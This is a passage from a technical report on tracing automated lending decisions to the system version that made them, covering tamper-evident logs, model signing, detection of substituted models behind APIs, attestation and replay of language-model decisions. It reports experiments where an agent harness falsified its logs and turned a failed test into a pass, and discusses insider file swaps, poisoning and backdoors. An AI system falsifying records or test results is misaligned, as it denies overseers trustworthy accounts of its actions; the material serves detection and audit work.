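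At 10,000 decisions a week, the lender's log reaches a million entries in 100 weeks. A hash tree with 20 levels can cover that many, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The proof that a record is in the log needs one hash per level, so with a common 32-byte hash it takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. The applicant refused in week 22 could check that their record was in the log without seeing anyone else's.

The auditor also needs to know that the lender has only added to the log. Suppose the log grows from four decisions to eight. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to h(EFGH), the combined hash of the four new decisions. The lender sends h(EFGH), and the auditor combines it with the old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If someone had changed any of the first four decisions, the two wouldn't match. This is a consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof.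 Other log sizes need several hashes, but the number of hashes still grows with the number of levels in the tree rather than the number of entries.

A dishonest lender could still keep two logs, showing one to its auditor and the other to applicants. Each log would pass every test on its own, so the people who receive roots have to compare them to expose the deception. In Crosby and Wallach's design, everyone who adds an entry immediately passes the new root to outside auditors. The design assumes at least one auditor is honest and works only if some auditor checks each root. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that vouch for websites' identities, uses the same kind of tree.

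### False and missing entries

An intact log can still be wrong. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could insert garbage, which the log would preserve. Suppose the lender's software recorded the version by copying a label from a settings page instead of hashing the file it had loaded. Every record from week 20 onwards would name the approved version, and every proof of the log's integrity would still succeed.

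A log can also omit actions, and Zhao proves that no check of an agent's own log can rule this out. The same log could come from a history in which a person approved every action, or from one in which the agent also took an unapproved action and never logged it. The hashes and signatures are valid in both cases, so nobody reading only this log can tell which history occurred.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and normally writes the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a made-up sentence. All 28 falsified logs passed the hash chain's verification.

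Careful reading often missed alterations to logs. In a test that altered copies of 115 logs in one place each, a panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. The language model that best distinguished the two sets flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered ones.

A second log, which the harness couldn't write to, gave much better results. It recorded the traffic between harness and model, the programs the harness started and the files it changed. A program checked each log against the other. In a test on 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs.

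The second log had to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the harness's log received the result. The record of model traffic therefore contained the same false result. But the second log also held the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The lender could compare its decision log with records kept by others. If the credit bureau counted 10,000 requests in a week and the log held 9,990 decisions, the lender would need to explain the difference of ten.

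### What software and standards provide

Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the code of 16 agent frameworks, the software people use to build and run agents, and had a second model from another company check its verdicts. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that.

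Records also had gaps when nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the logs for 19 of 28 runs were missing rejected replies. These results reflect the software's default logging, and an organisation can add its own. The software may also be insecure. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects.

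Shared formats would make it easier to link records from different systems. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has been developing one for generative AI. According to the database company Greptime (2026), successive releases added details of tool calls and then a record type for retrieval. In June 2026 the project moved this work to a separate repository, which still had no official release on 21 August (Wang, 2026). An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that captured prompts and answers to offer a way to turn this off. Capturing them was optional, so an organisation could have followed that version exactly and still have no record of what its model had read.

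*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, reached its final draft in mid-2026. The contents page of the 2025 draft, in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists adversarial attacks and model drift as separate events that trigger logging. It also lists a section on detecting anomalies in the logging component itself. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says that draft mainly requires logs to record details of errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identities. The draft imposed no fixed format.

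This would have been of limited use to the lender. Its software ran without errors after the edit, so there were no error details to log. The system could also log an "attack" or "drift" only if it had already detected which was happening, and that is what the lender's investigators want to find out.

Other proposals come closer to the record an agent needs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security checklist from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The checklist calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome, which covers the gap Zhao found in the draft on agent identity. Another internet draft, "Agent Audit Trail", proposes a standard logging format for autonomous AI systems and had reached revision 11 by November 2026, according to the reference list of *No Decision Without a Record* (2026). *Audit Trails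 for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working prototype that records events from fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring in one tamper-evident log, so an investigator could see a change to a model alongside the outputs that followed it.

### Would fuller logging solve attribution?

The argument for logging everything has four premises:

1. To find out whether a change caused a decision, an investigator compares the decision with what the approved baseline would have decided, keeping everything else the same.
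2. Everything needed for this comparison was inside the system when it made the decision.
3. The system can record all of it.
4. The record will still be there, complete and unaltered, when someone needs it.

If all four hold, an organisation that logs enough can attribute any changed decision.

This would be causal attribution only, since the comparison doesn't show who made the edit.

The system also didn't always contain everything the investigator needs. It did for the scorecard, which is simple arithmetic on recorded inputs. But it never contained a human reviewer's reasons, or repayment records for people the lender refused.

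Cost is a fairly weak objection to recording everything. If a scorecard record takes 5 KB, the lender adds 50 MB a week. An agent that made 20 model calls per application, each with 400 KB of context, would produce 80 GB a week, or about 4 TB a year. A lender of this size can afford that, and much of the text repeats from call to call, so it needn't store every copy. Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. The lender makes about one decision a minute, while Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions beforehand and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The exception is accelerator memory, which current tools can rarely capture.

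Privacy is a more serious objection. A record good enough to rerun an application contains the applicant's income, debts and payslips. Keeping these records for years gives attackers a valuable target and exposes every applicant's finances to any insider who can read the log. The lender can encrypt the records and limit access, but storing only hashes of the inputs wouldn't be enough. The lender could use a hash to confirm that a document produced later was the original, but it couldn't rerun the application without the document.

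Organisations delete records, partly for privacy, so a record may no longer exist when investigators need it. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that neither this rule nor the US rule for broker-dealers settles whether an agent's prompts and retrieved context count as records to keep. If the lender deleted its records after six months, the first ones from week 20 would disappear in week 46. It discovered the edit at the end of week 25, so it could suspend deletion in time. If discovery had taken nine months, the first three months of evidence would have been lost. A log can remain trustworthy after deletion under Crosby and Wallach's design, which lets an organisation delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else.

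The premise fails more badly if the attacker controls the software that writes the log. Hashes already held by outsiders protect entries written before the attack, but the attacker can make the software write false entries from then on. Logging more fields doesn't help if the same compromised software fills them in. The lender would need a second record that the attacker can't reach, but an insider with broad access might be able to reach both.

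More data doesn't necessarily lead to better conclusions. When Dai and colleagues gave language models the second log as well as the first, the rate at which the models identified the fault in the agent's task changed by two percentage points or less in the main set of runs. The second log was valuable because a program compared it with the first. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a related point about human oversight, which is that a log can formally meet a recording duty and still be useless as evidence if it doesn't show how the recorded events relate to each other. Once the lender has the basic record for each decision, it would probably gain more from an automatic weekly comparison with the credit bureau's records than from storing more detail.

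## How to establish which version was running

Suppose the lender rents a language model to assess applications, and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same all week. On Monday someone adds a sentence about self-employed income to the system prompt, the instructions sent to the model with every application. On Tuesday someone raises the score needed for approval, and on Wednesday someone edits the minimum income figure in the retrieval store. Is the lender running the same system on Thursday as it was on Sunday?

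For attribution, two set-ups are the same version only if they would make the same decision on every possible application. Comparing only the weights is not enough, because a self-employed applicant could be refused on Thursday for an application that would have passed on Sunday, even if the weights were the same on both days. Nobody can test every application, so in practice a version has to be defined by every part of the set-up that could change a decision.

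This rule produces many versions. If staff add 30 documents a day to the retrieval store, one at a time, the lender gets 30 new versions a day, most of which would give the same decision on nearly every application. The number is manageable because software can compute the identifiers, and staff can keep a familiar name for each approved release. A looser rule would leave some parts untracked, and an attacker could change those.

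The lender can build such an identifier from hashes. It hashes each part, lists the hashes in a fixed order and hashes the list. For parts x₁ to xₙ,

V = h(h(x₁) ‖ h(x₂) ‖ … ‖ h(xₙ)).

For the scorecard, the result might look like this, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Part | Approved version | Running in week 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter file (points and cut-off) | 4be1 | c07a |
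| Later decision rules | 91d3 | 91d3 |
| Data preparation code | e258 | e258 |
| Scoring software and its libraries | 0a6f | 0a6f |
| Combined identifier | 7d90 | 2f1b |

The combined identifiers differ, so the lender wasn't running its approved version in week 22. The other rows show that the parameter file was the only listed part that had changed.

A system built on a language model needs more rows: the weights, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, a snapshot of the retrieval store, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the serving software and hardware. Serving software can change a model's outputs even when the weights and settings stay the same, according to experiments cited in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

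### Hashes and signatures

A hash identifies a file by its contents. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say every claim about a model should be tied to its hash, because a filename or version tag can end up pointing to a different file. But a hash doesn't show who approved the file. The lender's insider could have hashed the altered file and entered its hash in the lender's records.

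A digital signature also identifies who approved the file. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Models usually consist of many files, so the OpenSSF Model Signing format puts one signature on a list of all the files and their hashes. The list can include weights, configuration, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). To verify a model, the user checks the signature on the list, recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the listed hash. If any hash doesn't match, the signature is invalid.

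Suppliers have begun to sign their models. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an AI security industry coalition, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models, with instructions for checking them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to verify that developers sign their weights, keep them under version control and validate them before deployment.

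A signature on the lender's parameter file would have stopped the week 20 edit from taking effect only if the scoring software refused to load files without a valid one. An insider who could also sign files could still have got the altered file accepted. CoSAI warns that signing keys can leak, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative to long-lived keys, in which the signer gets a short-lived certificate tied to a person's or program's identity and a transparency log records the signature. The insider could still sign the altered file, but the signature would be visible in the log. To catch it, the lender would have to read the log and notice that its credit committee hadn't asked for that signature.

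### Lineage and bills of materials

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the developer made it, so an investigator also needs the model's lineage. C2PA, a standard best known for detecting tampering with photographs and video, also covers models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a model as a product with ingredients. The ingredients of a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular purpose, are the base model and the extra training data. Each checkpoint similarly lists the previous checkpoint and the data used since, so an investigator can follow the chain back.

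The record needs a frozen copy of the data as well as its hash, because nobody can rebuild a dataset from a hash. C2PA's guidance adds that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the labels, the split between training and test data, or the order in which the model sees the examples. The record therefore has to cover all of these. Tan and colleagues would also record the training code, the library versions, the settings and random seeds, the hardware, and a checksum of the training log.

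An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into a system. A model registry lists an organisation's models, their versions and usually their approval status. Either can be incomplete or false. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors compare the registry with training logs and deployment records, which could reveal a model that ran without being registered. According to C2PA's guidance, SPDX 2.3, a common format for bills of materials, has no signature, so an attacker could edit the hashes it lists.

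Good lineage also lets an organisation search forward from a bad dataset to the models trained on it. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, described plans to do this by combining signatures, bills of materials and other records. The lender would need such a search to discover that its properly approved week-40 scorecard was trained on accounts chosen with the altered file.

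### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the fraud ring from the data poisoning example has made its occupation look safer in the lender's sample of past accounts. The lender, unaware of this, takes a snapshot of the sample, trains a scorecard on it and signs both. The scorecard gives extra points for the ring's occupation, but the valid signatures and complete lineage show that it is the one the lender approved. Comparing the running version with the approved one would not reveal the poisoning, because the approved version was trained on the poisoned sample.

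Signing can't prevent this because the damage came first. Google (2025) says signing could prevent most of the compromises on its map of how a model is built and delivered, but Tan and colleagues caution that integrity checks alone can't rule out a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that tracing a model's origin with attribution tools "is not a certificate of benign behavior". The signatures would still help once someone discovered the fraud, since they would show which data and scorecard the lender had used.

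A signature also doesn't prove that the signed file is the one that ran. Suppose the lender's scoring software reads the parameter file only when it starts. The insider could swap in the altered file, restart the software and put the approved file back. Every later check of the disk would find the approved file with a valid signature, while the software kept using the altered numbers in its memory.

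CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its publication. It also recommends checking the signature as late as possible, ideally just before the software loads the file into memory. A late check would catch the swapped file unless the insider had also altered the checking program. The lender can run a separate test using its decision records. If the approved file was the one running in week 22, it should reproduce the scores stored that week.

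### When a supplier runs the model

A customer who rents a model usually can't hash the weights, because the supplier keeps them. The customer has only the model's name, which can stay the same when the weights change. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and listed the change in its public changelog. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, had detected the change from the model's outputs.

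Asking the model which version it is doesn't help much. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, avoided such questions because a supplier can dictate the answer in the system prompt. Some services return a "system fingerprint", a code that typically changes when the supplier replaces the model. Lin and colleagues treat a change in this code as a sign of a possible switch, but the code also comes from the service under suspicion.

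Researchers have therefore looked for changes in the outputs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used thousands of queries from several benchmarks to compare versions of ChatGPT that the supplier had openly labelled as different. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether a service's answers differ from those of a reference copy by more than chance would explain. It measures the difference by counting the positions at which two texts have different tokens (words or pieces of words).

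Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made this cheap enough to repeat every hour. They sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities the model had assigned to its likeliest candidates. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i over 24 hourly samples and bᵢ is its average over the next 24, the difference across n tokens is

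D = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

The researchers flagged a change when D was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier offers a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers had no independent record of when the suppliers had made changes. When they asked, two suppliers didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. The researchers estimated that hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at one supplier's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

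Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues detected the Together AI switch from the text alone. They looked for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. With randomness at its minimum, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie.

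The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five such prompts and sampling each three times. If two outputs are equally likely, all three samples will agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% even when nothing has changed. Because one prompt's results on one day are therefore weak evidence of a change, the researchers averaged over the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight, one of which the changelog directly confirmed.

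### Detecting a partial substitution

A dishonest supplier could send only some requests to a cheaper model, so that most answers were genuine. Mei and colleagues designed their test for this case. It works only if the auditor has a copy of the advertised model's weights, which allows the auditor to calculate how surprising each returned token would be if that model had written it. For a response of L tokens,

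z = [(s₁ − H₁) + … + (s_L − H_L)] / √(σ₁² + … + σ_L²),

where s is a token's surprisal (minus the log of its probability), H is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and σ² is its variance. A response the advertised model really wrote should have a z near zero. A score above 3 suggests that another model wrote it.

Honest suppliers make a substituted model harder to detect because they choose different settings, such as penalties for repeating words, and rarely document them. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute produces individual responses whose scores are still unusual after that shift is removed. Mei and colleagues therefore adjust for the shift, count the scores above 3, and compare the count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

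The test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When each audit used 200 requests and a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Model Equality Testing detected no substitutions when it was calibrated on the same range of honest configurations and tried on short answers.

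The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. The test detected it 33% of the time on short answers from one supplier, but at most 7% of the time on long answers from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

If the lender's rented model decided 10,000 applications a week and the supplier used the previous release for a tenth of them, 1,000 decisions would come from the old release. At the 33% detection rate, one audit would probably miss this. Four independent audits would have an 80% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.67⁴), but at the highest false alarm rate in that setting, 3.5%, they would also have a 13% chance of falsely flagging an honest supplier (1 − 0.965⁴).

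The test also flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt to every request. It did so in 79% of audits that used short answers and 99% of those that used long ones. An auditor looking for a different model would call this a false alarm, but it would be a real change of version for the lender because an added instruction can change decisions.

Substitution may be more common among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Eleven failed a check of whether their answers matched the advertised model's characteristic patterns. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. Lin and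 colleagues also found undisclosed substitutions when they examined ten commercial gateways, which give access to many suppliers' models through one account.

These methods work only on a running service. If the lender starts monitoring in week 26, it can't learn which model answered in week 22. If it had monitored from the start, it would know roughly when the outputs shifted, but not which applicants the change affected or whether the supplier had changed the weights, the system prompt or the hardware.

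### Model version attestation

To connect one applicant's refusal to one version, the lender would need verifiable, timestamped evidence that a given output came from a given model version, configuration and context. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation. Without it, the regulator in their financial advice example has only transcripts and the version names the supplier reported, so it can't confirm that the updated model it is examining is the one that gave the bad advice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun read the EU's AI Act as pointing towards such attestation, but the Act doesn't define it.

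The simplest approach is for the supplier to issue a signed receipt with each answer, stating the time and the hashes of the model, configuration, input and output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model answered, rejects receipts because they come from the party the customer suspects of cheating. Receipts can't prove which model ran if the supplier is dishonest, but they could still reveal routine updates that an honest supplier made without telling anyone. They would also commit the supplier to an account that later evidence could contradict.

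Trusted hardware replaces the supplier's statement of which version was running with one signed by a chip. The chip hashes the software and model as they load, then signs the result with a key that its manufacturer controls. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. This would expose a swapped file that a disk check would miss, provided the hash covers that file. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attackers who infer secrets from signals such as power use. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the method ties a supplier to particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

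A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip maker. In the *NanoZK* (2026) design, the supplier publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. Each answer comes with a proof that the committed model produced it from the given input. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) stresses that the proof must bind the model, the input and the computation together, and that producing proofs is the computationally demanding part.

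The computing time a proof needs depends on the method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. Each proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. At one proof per application, the lender's 10,000 weekly applications would need 3.9 million seconds of computing, or seven machines running all week. If an agent made 20 model calls per application, the lender would need about 130 machines. A newer system, FlashProve, takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the prompt.

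These proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one in use, because they need whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, while suppliers run models in faster formats that round differently. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the two versions can diverge on long texts and where candidate tokens are nearly tied, and an honest supplier then can't produce a proof. For the lender, a small change would be most likely to reverse a decision when "approve" and "refuse" are nearly tied, so proofs could be missing for some of the cases that matter most.

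Other schemes need less computation. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their scheme adds 0.97% to the supplier's running time on LLaMA2 and 0.12% for the customer. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to all of the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a selection for checking. Its proofs are over 3 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and their security depends on an assumption about how distinguishable models are rather than on standard cryptography.

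Proving only a sample of decisions also reduces the computation needed. *NanoZK* suggests sampling for audits, and zkLLM could prove 200 of the lender's weekly decisions on one machine in about 22 hours. If the supplier had used another model for 1% of decisions, a random sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, provided the supplier had committed to its answers before learning which ones the lender would pick. But the applicant refused in week 22 would have only a 2% chance of being in the sample.

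Even a proof for every decision wouldn't fully identify the version. Each proof covers the model's input, including any retrieved text, so the lender could show that the model was given a page with the wrong minimum income. To show whether that page was the approved one, the lender would still need its own signed snapshot of the retrieval store.

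## Whether a past decision can be run again

Once the lender has the application it refused in week 22 and knows which version of the system made the decision, it can replay that decision. Replay means running a past input through a decision system again, in the same version or another, and comparing the results. What a replay can show depends on what the lender reruns.

| What the lender reruns | What the result can show |
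|---|---|
| Same-version replay: the application through the altered file | Whether the decision record is complete and names the version that ran |
| Baseline replay: the application through the approved file | What the approved version would have decided |
| Retraining: the building of a model, without the suspect data | What the model would have become without that data |

Suppose the applicant's stored score is 592 and the cut-off is 600. Same-version replay gives 592 again, which confirms the stored score. Baseline replay gives 607, so the approved version would have granted the loan and the alteration caused the refusal. The lender needs to run the same-version replay first, because a mismatch there would also cast doubt on the 607.

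Neither replay would expose the fault in the week-40 scorecard, which the lender built from accounts chosen with the altered file. The lender has to retrain the scorecard to find that fault.

### Why the same input can give different answers

A scorecard always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, which should make the answer repeatable.

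A model given the same input again often doesn't produce the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

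The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a different order can change the last digits of the result.

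The order in which a chip adds numbers depends mostly on batch size. Many people blame the chip's many cores, which may finish in a different sequence each time, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the main cause, since a chip that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results. A server processes requests in batches, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The size varies with how busy the server is, so an applicant's refusal could depend on how many other people's requests the server was handling. The applicant's decision record wouldn't contain those requests.

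A small difference can grow quickly. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most diverged almost immediately. A model that writes a long assessment before its verdict therefore has many chances to reach a different verdict when rerun.

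Different chips and software versions can also change the arithmetic. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a fault in the compiler, which translates a model's code for the chip, can do so too.

### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines rewrote the model's operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten operations were slower. On a smaller model, a test that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after the researchers improved one of the operations.

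vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, now offer modes of this kind. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. In another test the server handled 11 requests at once, and only one of them needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch still slowed down, from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system generates text at full speed, rechecks recent tokens in blocks of fixed size and redoes any that differ. It does this only for requests that need it. When 2% of requests did, the median response time in one test rose by 3%.

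*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured throughput losses of up to 74% for batch-invariant operation. Its own method processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant mode. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that specially written operations increased delay by only about 1.8% on one generation of Nvidia chips. These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

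A "deterministic" mode may also fail for some models. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores a model gives every possible next token, and counted a match only if every digit agreed. With one Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. With a Gemma model, none of the four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed all the tests in any category. In one set of tests that split the same prompt into pieces of different sizes, vLLM's mode matched in 0 of 90 comparisons. Most such mismatches are probably too small to change a token, but one could reverse a close decision.

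Qin and colleagues built a system that matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and used computer-checked proofs to cover cases they hadn't tested. The system is slower than the ordinary modes, and its guarantee, like that of Zhao and colleagues, doesn't extend to different hardware or software. So the lender would have to keep the same type of chip and software versions available for as long as it might need to replay a decision.

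If the lender ran its own model, it could avoid most of this by handling one application at a time, since it gets only about one a minute. That wouldn't be practical for a supplier serving thousands of customers from the same machines. Random sampling needn't prevent replay either. SGLang can generate its random choices from a stored number, called a seed, so that the same input and seed always give the same choice.

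All of these measures have to be in place when the system makes the decision. If the lender turns on a deterministic mode in week 26, the model may approve the application every time, but in week 22 the application could have been processed in a different batch and refused. The lender could easily mistake the repeatable answer for the original one.

### Replaying an agent

An agent's tools can also change the result of a rerun. If the lender reruns an application in week 26 and the agent requests a report from the credit bureau, the report will show the applicant's debts as of that week. The agent might also pay out a second loan. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a design for reconstructing agents' decisions, offers three substitutes for the real tool: the recorded response, a read-only copy of the tool, or a stub that imitates the recorded success or failure. The design logs each substitution as a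 possible reason for a different result.

Recorded tool responses are the obvious choice for baseline replay. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes giving a new model or prompt the tool results from real past cases and comparing its verdicts with the old ones. But recorded responses work only while the agent makes the same tool calls. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that the investigator needs a rule for calls with no recorded response. For example, the approved version might check an applicant's employer when the altered version hadn't.

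*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes an automatic check, before any rerun, that the record is good enough to replay the decision. The check looks for items that an agent's decision record should already contain, such as the model version and the permissions in force. It also looks for what any monitor of the agent could see and for enough detail to recreate the tools and their effects. It then rates replay as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists what is missing.

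The investigator also has to say what counts as the same result, because a rerun can match the original decision without matching the steps that led to it, or the reverse. Khatchadourian ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases. When Claude Sonnet 4 dealt with data errors, it reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%, so a matching decision doesn't show that the agent consulted the same information. In a compliance task, another model changed its decision on three cases even though it called the same tools in the same order.

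A few identical answers are weak evidence that a system is deterministic. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%. Eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

### When replay gives a probability

Suppose the lender had used a language model instead of the scorecard, and someone had altered its system prompt. The lender replays one refused application many times. The approved version refuses it 30% of the time and the altered version 50%. The lower bound on the probability of necessity, introduced earlier, is

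(0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 40%.

Between 40% and 100% of the altered version's refusals of this application are therefore due to the alteration. If the two versions' random choices are unrelated, the figure is 70%, because the approved version would have approved the application 70% of the time whatever the altered version did.

Comparing the approved version's replays with the original refusal alone would be misleading, because the altered version would also have approved this application half the time. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) avoid this mistake when testing whether one model can repair another's failed task by changing a single step. They restore the exact state before that step, make the change and let the original agent continue five times. They then repeat the process with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtract its success rate from that of the changed runs.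 The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo.

Canale and Soulis kept only cases with stable outcomes. A failed run qualified if at most 20% of its placebo runs succeeded, and a successful run qualified if at least 80% did. This removed 40 of 143 candidate runs. The lender can't exclude its unstable cases, because each one is somebody's loan application.

How many replays does the lender need? If it replays each version n times, independently, the 95% margin of error on the gap between refusal rates r₁ and r₀ is

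1.96 × √[(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀)) / n].

With rates of 50% and 30%, the sum in the brackets is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46. To estimate the 20-point gap to within 5 points, the lender needs

n = 0.46 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 707

replays of each version, or 1,414 in all. With only 50 of each, the margin would be about 19 points, barely enough to show that the alteration had any effect. Even after 707, the 40% is an estimate that could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 48%.

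A refused applicant's lawyer might object that replays show only what the model tends to do, while the decision in week 22 was a single random choice. For this applicant the objection is largely right, because the lender can't tell whether the alteration caused the refusal. The objection is weaker when the two versions behave very differently. If the approved version refused an application 1% of the time and the altered version refused it 99% of the time, the alteration would account for at least 0.98/0.99, or about 99%, of the altered version's refusals. If both versions refused it half the time, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and replay wouldn't help explain the individual refusal.

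The objection fails for groups, because chance differences tend to average out over many people. Suppose the language model's refusal rates for a week's 10,000 applications were the same as the scorecard's, 46% for the altered version and 43% for the approved one. By replaying each application once through each version, the lender could estimate the 3-point gap to within about 1.4 points. It could then tell a regulator that the alteration had caused a net increase of roughly 160 to 440 refusals that week, although it couldn't say which applicants had been refused because of the alteration.

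These estimates assume that the replayed model is the same one that ran in week 22. A lender that rents its model may be unable to confirm this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore expect such a firm to replay only the components it controls and to report probabilities.

### Why one retrained model isn't enough

If the lender fits its scorecard by logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution, retraining on the same accounts gives the same points every time. The lender would therefore need to leave out the suspect accounts and retrain the week-40 scorecard only once.

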